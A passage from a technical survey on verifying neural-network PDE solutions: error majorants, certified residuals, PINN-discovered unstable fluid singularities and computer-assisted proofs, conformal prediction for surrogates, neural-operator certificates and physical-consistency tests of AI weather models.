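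Subtracting g · r from the network's value gives exactly the finite-element value, so for a single linear problem the user might as well solve the finite-element system directly. Anwer and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method for networks that handle many loads or shapes, where an approximate correction that takes less computation may be enough. Users must also bound the difference between the finite-element solution and the true solution. Anwer and colleagues give a fully computable bound for one-dimensional reaction–diffusion equations, but other equations need a separate analysis.

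### Training on an error bound

Instead of certifying a network after training, a researcher can train it on a quantity that limits its error. Fanaskov and colleagues do this with error majorants, which are upper bounds that hold for any approximate solution. For the equation −φ″ = f on (−1, 1), with φ = 0 at both ends, let φ̃ be the network's output and w any smooth function. Write ‖g‖ for the square root of the integral of g². Then

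‖φ̃′ − φ′‖ ≤ ‖φ̃′ − w‖ + (2/π)·‖w′ + f‖.

To derive this, let e = φ̃ − φ. The integral of e′² is the integral of (φ̃′ − w)e′ plus the integral of (w − φ′)e′. Integration by parts turns the second integral into minus the integral of (w′ + f)e. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds each integral by a product of two norms. Because e is zero at both ends, ‖e‖ is at most (2/π)·‖e′‖, and dividing by ‖e′‖ gives the result.

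The right-hand side contains no unknown quantity. It equals the error when w is the true slope φ′, so training adjusts φ̃ and w together to minimize it. For the tent, where f = 0, the error in the slope is √2·α. Choosing w = 0 gives a bound of exactly √2·α, and no choice of w can give a lower one. If w instead follows the tent's own slope, it has to drop from α to −α at the corner. A drop over a width of 0.002 makes w′ so large that the bound rises to 28α.

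In experiments, the majorant, a guaranteed upper bound on the error, averaged 1.5 times the error for diffusion that depends strongly on direction and 1.7 times for diffusion combined with convection. For Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, training on the majorant reduced the error and the training time about tenfold.

The guarantee depends on accurate integrals. If the computer estimates them from sampled points and w drops sharply between two points, the calculated majorant can be too small. Mathematicians also have to derive a majorant for each type of equation.

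Führer and Rojas (2025), in *A posteriori analysis of neural network approximations of partial differential equations*, address a similar gap in methods based on the weak form. For a well-posed linear problem, they show that the error is comparable to the sum of two terms. The first measures how far the output violates the weak form for a finite set of test functions, and the second accounts for the violations those functions miss. For example, if the equation is −φ″ = f on (0, 1) and the test functions are sin(πx), sin(2πx), ..., sin(10πx), an error of 0.1·sin(20πx) leaves the first term at zero and appears only in the second.

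Führer and Rojas replace the second term with a computable local residual. They suggest either monitoring both terms during training or including both in the loss. The sum of the two terms is comparable to the error up to a constant factor, but the general theorem does not give a numerical value for that factor. The sum can therefore show whether the error is falling, but it does not give a certified value for the error.

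### What certification costs

Computing time rises steeply with the number of dimensions. Mukherjee and colleagues used 100 divisions in each direction, which gives 10,000 cells for one space dimension and time. Three space dimensions and time would need 100 million cells, and at the same 0.2 seconds per cell, certifying the residual would take about eight months. Splitting only the difficult regions, as ∂-CROWN does, reduces the number of cells, but that number still grows steeply as dimensions are added.

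Larger networks are also harder to certify. Each layer adds slack to the linear limits, and later layers can magnify it. Second derivatives add more slack because their formulas behave like those of a deeper network. The Burgers network had eight layers of only 20 neurons each. Eiras and colleagues expect larger networks to need tighter relaxations and better ways of choosing where to split.

Some equations have no known stability constant, and for others, such as the Navier–Stokes equations, the constant contains the gradient of the true solution. If the network's velocity conserves mass exactly and matches the periodic boundaries, rearranging the terms replaces that gradient with the gradient of the network's velocity. A computer can bound this gradient, but it still appears in an exponential.

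The error bound's exponential growth in time is often its most serious limit. Mukherjee and colleagues certified a PINN for the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how a mixture separates into two phases. Their settings were milder than those of Eiras and colleagues. A residual of at most 0.0228 and an initial error of at most 0.00066 gave an error bound of 0.041 at time 1. If the residual stayed within 0.0228 until time 10, the formula would give a bound of about 520, although the solution always stays between −1 and 1.

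Part of this growth is an artefact of the formula. Errors grow near u = 0, where the mixture is unstable, but shrink once it has separated and u is close to 1 or −1. A bound that used the local rate at each stage would be much smaller. In a chaotic flow, however, small errors do grow exponentially, so extending a useful guarantee by each additional unit of time requires reducing the residual by a constant factor.

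## Singularities in fluid equations: from a tiny residual to a proof

A certified error bound compares a network's output with a true solution, so it assumes that the solution exists. Mathematicians who study singularities can't assume this, because they are trying to prove it. A singularity, or blow-up, forms when a smooth flow develops an infinite speed or an infinitely steep gradient in finite time. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute posed in 2000 is whether the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations allow this. The same question arises for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so the equations would no longer describe them at a singularity.

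Burgers' equation without viscosity, u_t + u·u_x = 0, has a blow-up that takes one line to calculate. Follow a point that moves with the flow, and let w be the slope u_x there. Differentiating the equation gives

w′ = −w².

If w is −1 at time zero, then w = −1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1, when the shock forms. In three dimensions, pressure and sideways motion can counteract the steepening, and no calculation this short settles whether a singularity forms.

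### Turning a blow-up into a fixed shape

A simulation that follows the flow through time needs an ever finer grid as the gradient grows. Self-similar coordinates avoid this by magnifying the flow at the same rate as it shrinks. For a blow-up at x = 0 and time 1, write

u(x,t) = (1 − t)^λ·U(y), with y = x/(1 − t)^(1+λ).

The function U is the profile, and the scaling rate λ determines how fast the steep region shrinks. After substitution, every term of Burgers' equation contains the factor (1 − t)^(λ−1). Dividing by it leaves an equation without time:

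−λU + ((1 + λ)y + U)·U′ = 0.

Any smooth solution of this equation gives a flow that keeps its shape while its gradient, U′(y)/(1 − t), grows to infinity. Finding a singularity therefore reduces to finding one profile and one number.

For Burgers' equation, both λ and the profile U are known. The profiles satisfy y = −U − U·|U|^(1/λ), which is smooth only if 1/λ is an even number, so λ must be 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on. At λ = 0.4, the equation still has a solution, but the solution's fourth derivative is infinite at y = 0. The equations of greater interest have no such formula, and researchers have to find λ and U together.

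The profile for λ = 1/2 is stable. A typical starting profile looks like −x + cx³ near its steepest point, with c above zero, and all such starting profiles lead to the λ = 1/2 shape. The profile for λ = 1/4 arises only if c is exactly zero, so that the next term after −x is x⁵. If c is 0.001 instead, the cubic term becomes as large as the x⁵ term about a millionth of a time unit before the singularity, and the flow turns towards the stable profile. The profile for λ = 1/6 arises only if two coefficients are zero.

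Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025) write in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* that mathematicians expect any self-similar singularities of the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations in unbounded space to be unstable too. A simulation that steps through time tends to miss an unstable singularity, because small numerical errors push the flow away from it. A PINN that solves the profile equation takes no steps in time, so this instability doesn't affect it. In the flow past a cylinder, this insensitivity to instability was a drawback, because it let networks settle on an unstable steady wake.

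### The first network profile and the first proof

In 2014, Luo and Hou published simulations of an Euler flow in a cylinder, with the fluid in the top and bottom halves spinning in opposite directions. The simulations strongly suggested a singularity, but one that depends on the cylinder's wall. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, explained in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that with a wall, the singularity may come from the fluid's interaction with the boundary, whereas without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff".

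In a 2023 paper, Wang, Lai, Gómez-Serrano and Buckmaster used a PINN to find the self-similar profile behind Luo and Hou's flow. They solved the Boussinesq equations, which describe flow driven by temperature differences, with an error of about 10⁻³. Next to a wall, these equations are equivalent to the Euler equations for a flow symmetrical about an axis, apart from extremely small terms. In a two-part paper from 2022 and 2023, Chen and Hou gave a computer-assisted proof that Luo and Hou's flow does form a singularity from smooth data.

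The network produced the first numerical approximation of the profile. But Wang, Bennani and colleagues, who include all four of the network's creators, consider errors of 10⁻³ too large for a rigorous proof. Chen and Hou must therefore have started from a more accurate approximation. Their theorem confirms the scenario seen in the network's solution, but it does not verify the solution itself.

### From 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹³

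*Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, a collaboration between universities and Google DeepMind, used PINNs to look for unstable profiles in three systems. The simplest is the Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos (CCF) equation, a one-dimensional model of the Euler equations. Its profile equation is

Ω + ((1 + λ)y − U)·Ω′ − Ω·U′ = 0,

where Ω is the profile of the vorticity, the local spin of the fluid, and U is the velocity. The second system describes a fluid that moves through a porous material such as soil. If H is the profile of its density, then

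−λH + ((1 + λ)y + U)·∇H = 0.

This looks almost the same as the equation for Burgers' profile. It is much harder to solve because the velocity at each point depends on the density everywhere. The third system is the Boussinesq equations beside a wall,

θ_t + u·∇θ = 0, ω_t + u·∇ω = θ_x,

where the flow carries the temperature θ along, and temperature differences along the wall create vorticity ω. In both two-dimensional systems, the velocity also has to conserve volume.

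Wang, Bennani and colleagues built what they knew about each solution into the formula for the network's output. For the Boussinesq equations, the vorticity has the form

Ω(y₁,y₂) = [y₁/√(1 + y₁² + y₂²)] · N(q,β) · q,

with q = (1 + y₁² + y₂²)^(−1/(2(1+λ))) and β = y₂/√(1 + y₁² + y₂²). The network N receives only q and β, which don't change when y₁ changes sign. The first factor does change sign, so the vorticity always has the required mirror symmetry. The factor q gives it the right rate of decay far from the origin. Since q and β stay within fixed limits, the network also covers the whole infinite half-plane without cutting it off at some distance.

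Zero is a solution of these equations, as it is of the convection equation, so to exclude it the loss fixes the value of one quantity at a point where the profile is steep. The loss also penalises the first and second derivatives of the residual. Like Andersen and Matsubara's slope penalty, this helps keep the residual small between the collocation points.

For the Boussinesq equations, a profile that is smooth at the origin must satisfy λ = −3 − 2s, where s is the slope of the velocity along the wall at that point. The program can therefore calculate λ from the current solution during training. Treating λ as another adjustable weight worked for the stable profiles but was unreliable for the unstable ones.

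Most of the gain in precision came from two changes to the training. The first was a Gauss–Newton optimiser. At each step, it replaces every residual with a linear approximation in the weights, then solves the resulting least-squares problem. This requires a matrix with a row and a column for each weight, so a network with 10,000 weights needs 100 million entries. That makes the method impractical for most neural networks, but these had at most tens of thousands of weights. The optimiser reduced the largest residual to about 10⁻⁸ in 50,000 steps, which took about three hours on one A100 graphics card. L-BFGS and other standard optimisers did much worse.

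The second change was to train another network to correct the first. If R is the first network's residual, the correction δ approximately satisfies the linear equation Dδ = −R, where D is the profile equation linearised around the first solution. The same idea can be used to solve x² = 2. A first guess of 1.41 has a residual of 1.41² − 2 = −0.0119. Dividing 0.0119 by the slope, 2.82, gives a correction of 0.00422, and the new guess, 1.41422, has a residual of about 0.00002. Because the first network's residual varies rapidly in space, the second network receives sines and cosines of a matching frequency as inputs. For two of the CCF profiles, this two-stage training reduced the residual by five orders of magnitude to about 10⁻¹³, the limit set by rounding errors in double precision.

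### Steeper profiles and the follow-up

Mathematicians want the more unstable profiles because their singularities can form despite stronger friction. In a region of width (1 − t)^(1+λ), friction of order α (ordinary viscosity has α = 2) smooths the flow at a rate proportional to (1 − t)^(−α(1+λ)), while the flow steepens at a rate proportional to 1/(1 − t). Near time 1, the flow steepens faster than friction smooths it if α(1 + λ) is below 1. For the CCF equation, the first unstable profile has λ ≈ 0.606, which suggests that singularities can form up to α ≈ 0.62. The second unstable profile, which the PINN discovered, raises this estimated limit to about 0.68.

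The more unstable profiles also have steeper gradients, which make them harder to compute. In *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks*, Wang, Léger and colleagues (2025) found that giving the steep region extra weight could make the solution worse, while reducing its weight to about a tenth of the usual value helped. They therefore divided the residual at each point by the local gradient to make the relative error similar everywhere.

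| Equation | Profiles | Largest residual, September 2025 | Largest residual, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCF | Stable and first unstable | about 10⁻¹³ | about 10⁻¹³ |
| CCF | Second unstable | about 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻¹³ |
| Porous media | Stable and three unstable | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹¹ |
| Boussinesq | Stable and three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | not reported |

The new method also confirmed a fourth unstable profile for the porous-media equation. The September paper had proposed the rule 1/λ ≈ 1.1459n + 0.9723 for this equation's nth unstable profile. For n = 4, the rule gives λ = 0.18, but the follow-up found the profile at λ close to 0.2, so the rule is only a rough guide for searches. A search for a third unstable CCF profile found none with λ above 0.455.

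Before they changed the loss, Wang, Léger and colleagues trained several networks on the porous-media equation with the same fixed λ and different random starts. Every run reached a residual of about 10⁻⁶, yet any two solutions differed by about 10⁻⁴ on average and by 10⁻³ in the steep region, so at least one solution in each pair had an average error at least about 50 times its residual. With the new loss, the solutions differed by about 10⁻⁸, roughly the size of their residuals.

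The scaling rate of the second unstable CCF profile also changed, from 0.4703 in September to 0.4713 in November. A residual of 10⁻⁷ was evidently not small enough to determine the third decimal place.

### Checks on the scaling rate and the unstable modes

A small residual is especially weak evidence for a particular λ. At a slightly wrong value, the equation may still have a solution that isn't smooth, like the Burgers profile at λ = 0.4. A smooth network can approximate that solution closely, with a noticeable residual only near the origin. Wang, Bennani and colleagues therefore trained more networks with λ fixed at values around the one they had found, with five random starts for each value. For the Boussinesq profiles, the residual was lowest at the original value and rose on both sides. It was flat around the minimum, and the width of this flat region shows how many digits of λ are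 reliable.

They also counted the ways in which each profile is unstable. If Φ is a profile and Ψ a small disturbance, the equation

D[Φ]Ψ = μΨ

picks out the disturbances that keep their shape while they grow or shrink, called modes. D[Φ] is the linearised equation, and in self-similar coordinates a mode grows if μ is positive. Some growing modes are trivial, since they only shift the time or place of the blow-up. Leaving these out, the Burgers profile for λ = 1/4 has one unstable mode that preserves its symmetry, the cubic term, and the profile for λ = 1/6 has two.

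Wang, Bennani and colleagues trained further PINNs to find Ψ and μ. In all three systems, they found exactly n unstable modes for the nth unstable profile. This is useful evidence that the profiles are genuine, because the training didn't use that number as a target and there is no particular reason to expect it from a spurious profile. The pattern also suggests that they hadn't skipped a profile in the range they searched. The count isn't certain, though, since they looked only for real values of μ and could have missed oscillating modes. They also found a candidate for a fourth unstable Boussinesq profile but couldn't determine its λ reliably.

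### The Newton–Kantorovich condition

None of these checks proves that a true profile exists, and neither does a residual of 10⁻¹³. For example, x = 0 leaves a residual of 10⁻¹³ in the equation x² + 10⁻¹³ = 0, which has no real solution.

The Newton–Kantorovich theorem gives a condition under which an approximate solution must have a true one nearby. Write the profile equation as F(Φ) = 0, with the normalisation included, and let Φ̂ be the approximate solution. The theorem needs three numbers:

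- ε, an upper limit on the size of the residual F(Φ̂);
- K, an upper limit on the inverse of the linearised equation at Φ̂, which says how far a residual of size 1 can move the solution of that linear equation;
- L, the Lipschitz constant of the derivative of F, which limits how quickly the linearised equation changes near Φ̂.

If K²Lε is at most 1/2, a true solution exists within a distance of 2Kε.

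K plays the same role as a stability constant, but the theorem also proves that a solution exists. For x² = 2 and the guess 1.41, ε is 0.0119, K is 1/2.82 and L is 2. This gives K²Lε = 0.003, so a solution must lie within 0.0084 of the guess. The actual distance is 0.0042. For x² + 10⁻¹³ = 0, which has no real solution, K²Lε = 1/2 + 10⁻¹³/(2x²). This is above 1/2 for every possible guess, so the theorem never applies.

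Fluid equations can have a much larger K. Take invented values of K = 10⁴ and L = 1:

| Residual ε | K²Lε | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 100,000 | No conclusion |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1 | No conclusion |
| 10⁻¹³ | 0.00001 | True solution within 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

With these values, an error like the first network profile's would be too large for a proof, and even 10⁻⁸ would be slightly too large. The precision a real proof needs depends on the equation and on how tightly mathematicians can bound K and L.

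All three numbers have to be proved limits. The residuals of Wang, Bennani and colleagues are the largest values on a dense grid, so the residual could be larger between grid points. Rounding errors also matter at 10⁻¹³. Interval arithmetic deals with both problems by bounding the residual over whole cells and rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, so that 1/3 becomes a range such as 0.333 to 0.334. Buckmaster describes this as a way of "transforming numerical evidence into rigorous mathematical fact" in the abstract of a July 2026 talk, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026).

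K is usually the hardest to bound because it concerns every possible disturbance of the profile, not just one function. A common strategy is to compute the effect of finitely many disturbances numerically and bound the rest by hand.

The proof uses the network only as a formula for Φ̂, so it doesn't depend on how the network works. A mathematician could fit polynomials to the network's output, discard the weights and use the polynomials in the proof instead. The result would be just as certain, though we would understand the network no better.

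The researchers did learn something about the fluids while building the networks. For example, they examined the output of early runs, not the weights, and saw signs that the porous-media and Boussinesq solutions vanish faster near the origin than their symmetry requires. Building this into the formula made training more stable.

### What mathematicians have proved since

When *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* appeared in September 2025, its authors were preparing a computer-assisted proof for the CCF equation and thought their residuals were small enough for it. In the same month, *Nonuniqueness of Leray–Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier–Stokes Equation* (Hou, Wang and Yang, 2025) gave a computer-assisted proof, based on a self-similar solution, that the Navier–Stokes equations without an external force can have two different finite-energy weak solutions with the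 same starting state.

In 2026, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu proved that solutions of the porous-media equation can form a singularity under a smooth external force. Their flow is periodic and has no wall, so the proof doesn't confirm the network's profiles, which need a wall but no force. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* proves that solutions of the Euler equations can form a singularity with neither a wall nor a force. Its construction repeatedly amplifies localised oscillations.

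Two proofs in 2026 settled the Navier–Stokes question, the first with an external force and the second without. In September, a system of AI agents at OpenAI proved that a fluid initially at rest can develop infinite speed under a smooth force. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs the flow analytically, as a shrinking vortex, without using a profile found by a neural network. It defines the force as the residual of the chosen flow, so the equation holds automatically. The difficulty is keeping that residual smooth while the speed becomes infinite. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blow-up without a force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then used perturbation theory to obtain an exact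 one. The computer-checked part of the proof assumes that the numerical profile exists, and Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* on 21 November that they had not yet released it. It is not publicly known whether a neural network found that profile.

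## Surrogates and weather models: checking networks that never saw the equation

The residual depends only on a network's output, so a user can also compute it for a network that learned from examples alone. Many such networks are surrogates, learned models that replace a slow simulation. A neural operator is a surrogate that takes a whole function as input, such as a starting state, and outputs the states that follow. Researchers train it on runs of a conventional solver. It then handles new starting states in a fraction of the solver's time, but gives no warning when its output is wrong.

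### Conformal prediction with residuals

A user needs a threshold for the residual to decide which runs to trust. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, set one using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past scores to bound the next one with a chosen probability. Suppose a user runs the network from 99 random starting states, computes a residual for each run and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. If the next starting state comes from the same source, its residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 residuals, so it has a 90% chance of staying within the threshold, whatever the network or the equation.

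Conformal prediction normally scores each run by its distance from the true solution. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification for Operator Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2024) did this for flow through a porous material and air pressure on cars. This scoring requires true solutions that the network has not trained on. Gopakumar and colleagues don't need them because they use the residual, which is always zero for a true solution.

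Their method comes in two versions. The marginal version sets a separate threshold for each grid cell and time step. At 90% coverage, a run with 64 × 64 cells and 20 time steps will exceed its thresholds in about 8,000 places on average. The joint version sets one threshold for the largest scaled residual anywhere in the run, so a user can accept or reject whole runs and send the rejected ones to a conventional solver. The resulting limits are much wider than the marginal ones, about 50 times as wide for Burgers' equation.

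Gopakumar and colleagues tested the method on the advection, Burgers, wave and Navier–Stokes equations and on magnetohydrodynamics, which describes electrically conducting fluids. They also applied it to two surrogates for fusion reactors. In three of the tests they aimed for 95% coverage, using starting states from inside and outside the training range.

| Equation | Error, inside the range | Coverage | Error, outside the range | Coverage |
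|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 0.000018 | 95.5% | 0.0025 | 95.4% |
| Navier–Stokes | 0.00011 | 95.4% | 0.0037 | 95.6% |
| Magnetohydrodynamics | 0.0022 | 95.5% | 0.047 | 95.7% |

Outside the training range, the errors were 21 to 138 times larger, but coverage hardly changed. This follows from the theorem if the calibration runs also come from the new range, because a worse network has larger residuals, which raise the threshold. Coverage therefore shows only that a run is typical of the network. The threshold is more informative, since for the advection equation a poorly trained network had much wider limits than a good one at the same coverage.

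A low threshold does not guarantee a small error. For example, a network that outputs zero for every starting state satisfies the wave equation exactly. Its calibration residuals are all zero, so the threshold is zero and every run passes, unless the check includes the jump from the starting state to the first output. Gopakumar and colleagues state that their limits apply to the residual and not to the physical quantities. Converting them into limits on the physical quantities again requires a stability constant. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) instead calibrates the ratio of the actual prediction error to an estimated one, which requires true solutions.

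### Certificates for neural operators

Conformal prediction allows a fixed share of failures. In *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) instead prove bounds on a single run's residual that hold everywhere in the domain, as Eiras and colleagues did for PINNs.

Each layer of a Fourier neural operator, the type they studied, combines values from the whole domain through an integral, which the software approximates with a sum over grid points. A certificate for the sum can miss what happens between those points. Hsiang and colleagues give the example of a simple operator that keeps the average of its input, halves the slowest wave and removes everything else. The function 0.1·(1 − cos 16πx) is zero at eight evenly spaced grid points, so adding it to the input changes nothing there. But its average is 0.1, so the true output rises by 0.1 everywhere.

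Their method therefore also bounds the error of every integral. Otherwise, it uses interval arithmetic on small cells to bound the full residual, then a stability constant to bound the error.

| Equation | Certified limit on the residual | Certified limit on the error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 0.111 | 0.016 | 0.0031 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 2.94 | 0.37 | 0.0049 |
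| Helmholtz | 0.283 | 18 | 0.0007 |
| Burgers (L² norm) | 0.270 | 1.02 | 0.0024 |

Each calculation took less than ten minutes, though the networks were small. For the one-dimensional Poisson equation, −u″ = a on an interval of length 1, the stability constant is 1/8. The residual contributes 0.014 to the error limit, and the boundary values contribute about 0.002. The total is about five times the measured error.

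For the Helmholtz equation, −u″ − κ²u = a, the limit on the error is about 26,000 times the measured error. This equation describes resonance, such as a wine glass vibrating at its natural pitch. A residual in the form of a wave with frequency ω causes an error 1/(ω² − κ²) times as large, which is very large when ω is close to κ. The certificate has to cover that worst case, but this network's residual evidently contained little of the resonant frequency. The limit on the residual is within 0.001 of the true maximum, so almost all the excess comes from the stability constant.

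Hsiang and colleagues also certified the residual of a network for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos. They fed the network's output back in for 25 steps. The residual stayed below 10 for eight steps, then jumped to about 100,000 as sharp features developed. The certified range stayed narrow throughout, so the jump came from the network and not from a loose bound. Unlike an ordinary neural operator, this network had been trained with a penalty on the residual.

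### Errors from the grid

Most surrogates output values on a grid, so a user has to estimate derivatives from differences between neighbouring values. The usual central difference for the slope at x is

[u(x + h) − u(x − h)]/2h,

where h is the grid spacing. For u = sin(8πx), the exact slope is 8π·cos(8πx), while the central difference gives this slope multiplied by sin(8πh)/(8πh). With h = 1/128, the factor is 0.9936, so the difference understates the slope by about 0.64% even though every grid value is exact.

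The time spacing is often coarser, because a surrogate takes long steps. The wave u = sin(8π(x − t)) satisfies u_t + u_x = 0 exactly, and each term has a height of 25.1. If the output times are 1/32 apart, the central difference understates u_t by 10%. The errors in the two terms no longer cancel, and the exact solution appears to have a residual of height 2.3.

A network that reduced this approximate residual to zero would be wrong, because on the same grid its wave would travel about 14% too fast. A fair test therefore compares the network's residual with that of reference data, calculated using the same differences. Gopakumar and colleagues recommend doing this with a single conventional simulation to find reasonable thresholds. A residual far below that of the reference is also a warning sign.

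### Physical tests for weather forecasts

The best-known networks trained without equations forecast the weather. Most of them learned from ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based forecasting model to fill the gaps. They take the state of the atmosphere on a global grid with points about 28 km apart, predict the state some hours later, often six, and feed that prediction back in to forecast further ahead.

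The full residual cannot be computed from these forecasts. In the six hours between outputs, a wind of 20 metres per second carries air about 430 km, or 15 grid cells, so the difference between successive outputs is a poor estimate of the rate of change at any moment. Many models output only 13 levels of the atmosphere. The equations also contain terms for condensation, radiation and friction, which the public forecasts usually do not include.

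Meteorologists instead test relationships that hold approximately at a single moment. One is hydrostatic balance, in which the upward push of pressure supports the weight of the air. It implies that a layer between two pressure levels thickens as it warms. Between 850 and 500 hectopascals (hPa), roughly 1.5 and 5.5 km up, the layer thickens by about 15.5 metres for each 1 °C of warming. Another is geostrophic balance, in which the pressure force offsets the Coriolis force from the Earth's rotation. At a latitude of 45°, if the height of a pressure level changes by 100 metres over 1,000 km, the balanced wind is about 9.5 metres per second. This balance doesn't apply near the equator, where the Coriolis force is weak. A realistic forecast should depart from both balances in storms, because real storms do.

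Other tests examine the model's response to an artificial disturbance or its energy spectrum, which shows how much of the wind's energy is in large and small patterns.

Two early studies of Pangu-Weather reached different conclusions. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, concluded that Pangu-Weather's forecasts lacked the fidelity and physical consistency of physics-based ones. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four experiments unlike anything in the network's training data and found that it behaved realistically.

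Hakim and Masanam started from the average weather of a season, corrected the network's output so that this average stayed constant, and added a local disturbance. Its effects spread outwards at realistic speeds, although the researchers had expected them to appear all over the globe immediately, since nothing in the training prevented that. In one experiment, they lowered the 500 hPa level by up to 100 metres in one area and left the winds unchanged. After an hour, air was flowing inwards at about 5 metres per second. The wind then gradually turned clockwise, and by six hours it blew almost parallel to the height contours, as geostrophic balance requires. In another experiment, weak low-pressure areas grew into hurricanes only if they started more than about 5 hPa deep, and removing the moisture from the air prevented this growth.

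The two results are compatible because Hakim and Masanam judged whether the patterns were qualitatively right and made no direct comparison with a physics-based model, so forecasts could pass their test and still be inconsistent in detail. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) repeated the approach for ocean waves. When the researchers added a patch of swell to a calm ocean, the network's response captured the key physical processes.

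### Balances and energy in recent tests

*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) compared ten-day forecasts for every day of 2020 with ERA5. They measured each forecast's departure from balance and subtracted ERA5's own departure, which removes much of the error caused by the grid. The table also gives the wavelength at which a forecast first loses more than half of ERA5's wind energy. HRES is a conventional physics-based model, and NeuralGCM combines a conventional solver with neural networks. The other three models learned from data alone.

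| Model, at ten days | Excess geostrophic imbalance (m/s) | Excess hydrostatic imbalance (m²/s²) | Wavelength where energy is lost (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 0.2 | −1.7 | 112 (grid limit) |
| NeuralGCM | −0.5 | −11.9 | 315 (grid limit) |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.8 | −12.3 | 505 |
| GraphCast | 2.1 | −19.5 | 1,127 |
| FuXi | 28.8 | −33.6 | 3,128 |

The negative values in the hydrostatic column mean that the forecasts are closer to perfect balance than ERA5 is. Ranking the models by smallest imbalance would put GraphCast above HRES, although GraphCast has lost much of its detail. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute the low imbalance to this smoothing. GraphCast's hydrostatic deficit is small, equivalent to a temperature difference of about 0.13 °C, whereas FuXi's geostrophic imbalance is as large as a storm-force wind.

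GraphCast also loses about 0.003% of the atmosphere's dry air per day. Over ten days this lowers the average surface pressure by about 0.3 hPa, which matters little for a forecast but would add up in a climate simulation.

Training on the mean squared error smooths forecasts. Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 10 units in one of two neighbouring cells, each equally likely. A forecast that picks one cell has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 200 if it is wrong, or 100 on average. A forecast of 5 units in both cells always has a squared error of 50, so training favours the blurred storm even though it never occurs. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) finds that most models trained on this error lose kinetic energy as the forecast proceeds, whereas FourCastNet 3, which was trained on a probabilistic score, gains it.

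Fine grids bring a different problem. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues, 2026) tested Bris, a Norwegian network with a grid spacing of 2.5 km over northern Europe, on a severe storm in July 2023. Six hours ahead, Bris placed the storm's centre within 17 km of the true position, compared with 14 km for a physics-based model, and its wind errors were lower on average. But its winds were much further from geostrophic balance than the physics-based model's, and at small scales its vertical motion did not match the air flowing in and out horizontally, although conservation of mass requires the two to match.

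The cause was fine noise in the output, which acts like the ripple on the convection wave. If the height of a pressure level is wrong by 1 metre over 5 km, the calculated geostrophic wind at that latitude is wrong by about 16 metres per second. When Pasquini and colleagues averaged the fields over squares of 13 × 13 cells, most of the excess imbalance disappeared. But smoothing did not restore the real departures from balance that drive a storm's development, and Pasquini and colleagues advise against using the forecasts to study such processes.

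### Correcting one variable to see if the others follow

Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, tested how four networks relate one variable to another. They let each network run for 30 days, by which time its forecast no longer matched the actual weather. For another 30 days, they replaced only its temperatures with the true ones every six hours. In the real atmosphere, temperature determines the thickness of each layer, thickness determines the pressure differences, and these drive the wind. A network that has learned these relationships should therefore correct its pressure and wind fields. In a separate run, they inserted the true winds instead.

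| Network | Reduction in 500 hPa height error, true temperatures | Reduction in wind error near the equator, true temperatures | Reduction in temperature error, true winds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 66% to 82% | 52% | 69% |
| Prithvi WxC | 41% to 68% | 31% | 71% |
| FourCastNet V2 | 19% to 40% | 6% | 55% |
| GraphCast | −162% to 5% | −8.5% | 28% |

The ranges cover four latitudes, and negative values mean the true data made the forecast worse. Aurora, Prithvi WxC and FourCastNet V2 largely pass. Realistic errors in the inserted temperatures changed the improvement in their winds by less than 3.5 percentage points. GraphCast does much better outside the tropics when it receives true winds, which reduce its temperature error by 69% at 40° north.

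Diggikar and colleagues inserted the true temperatures into GraphCast's forecast only at the lower 26 of its 37 levels. When they inserted them at every level, the forecast became unstable, with winds of nearly 1,900 metres per second near the South Pole. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) found a related weakness by adding noise to the starting state. GraphCast's error grew exponentially, whereas Aurora removed the noise and continued to produce realistic weather. Pangu-Weather's error also stabilised, but its fields became unrealistic.

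Diggikar and colleagues used one run per experiment, all starting on the same date, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance. The gap between Aurora and GraphCast is far larger.

### Physics in the loss and physics in the data

These results show that a network can produce physically consistent output without having the equations in its training. Aurora adjusts its winds to new temperatures even near the equator, where the simple geostrophic relationship fails. Koyamada and Ohtani's data-trained network, which beat a PINN on a heat problem, is a much smaller example. The large differences between Aurora and GraphCast, neither of which has equations in its loss, suggest that other design choices matter a great deal.

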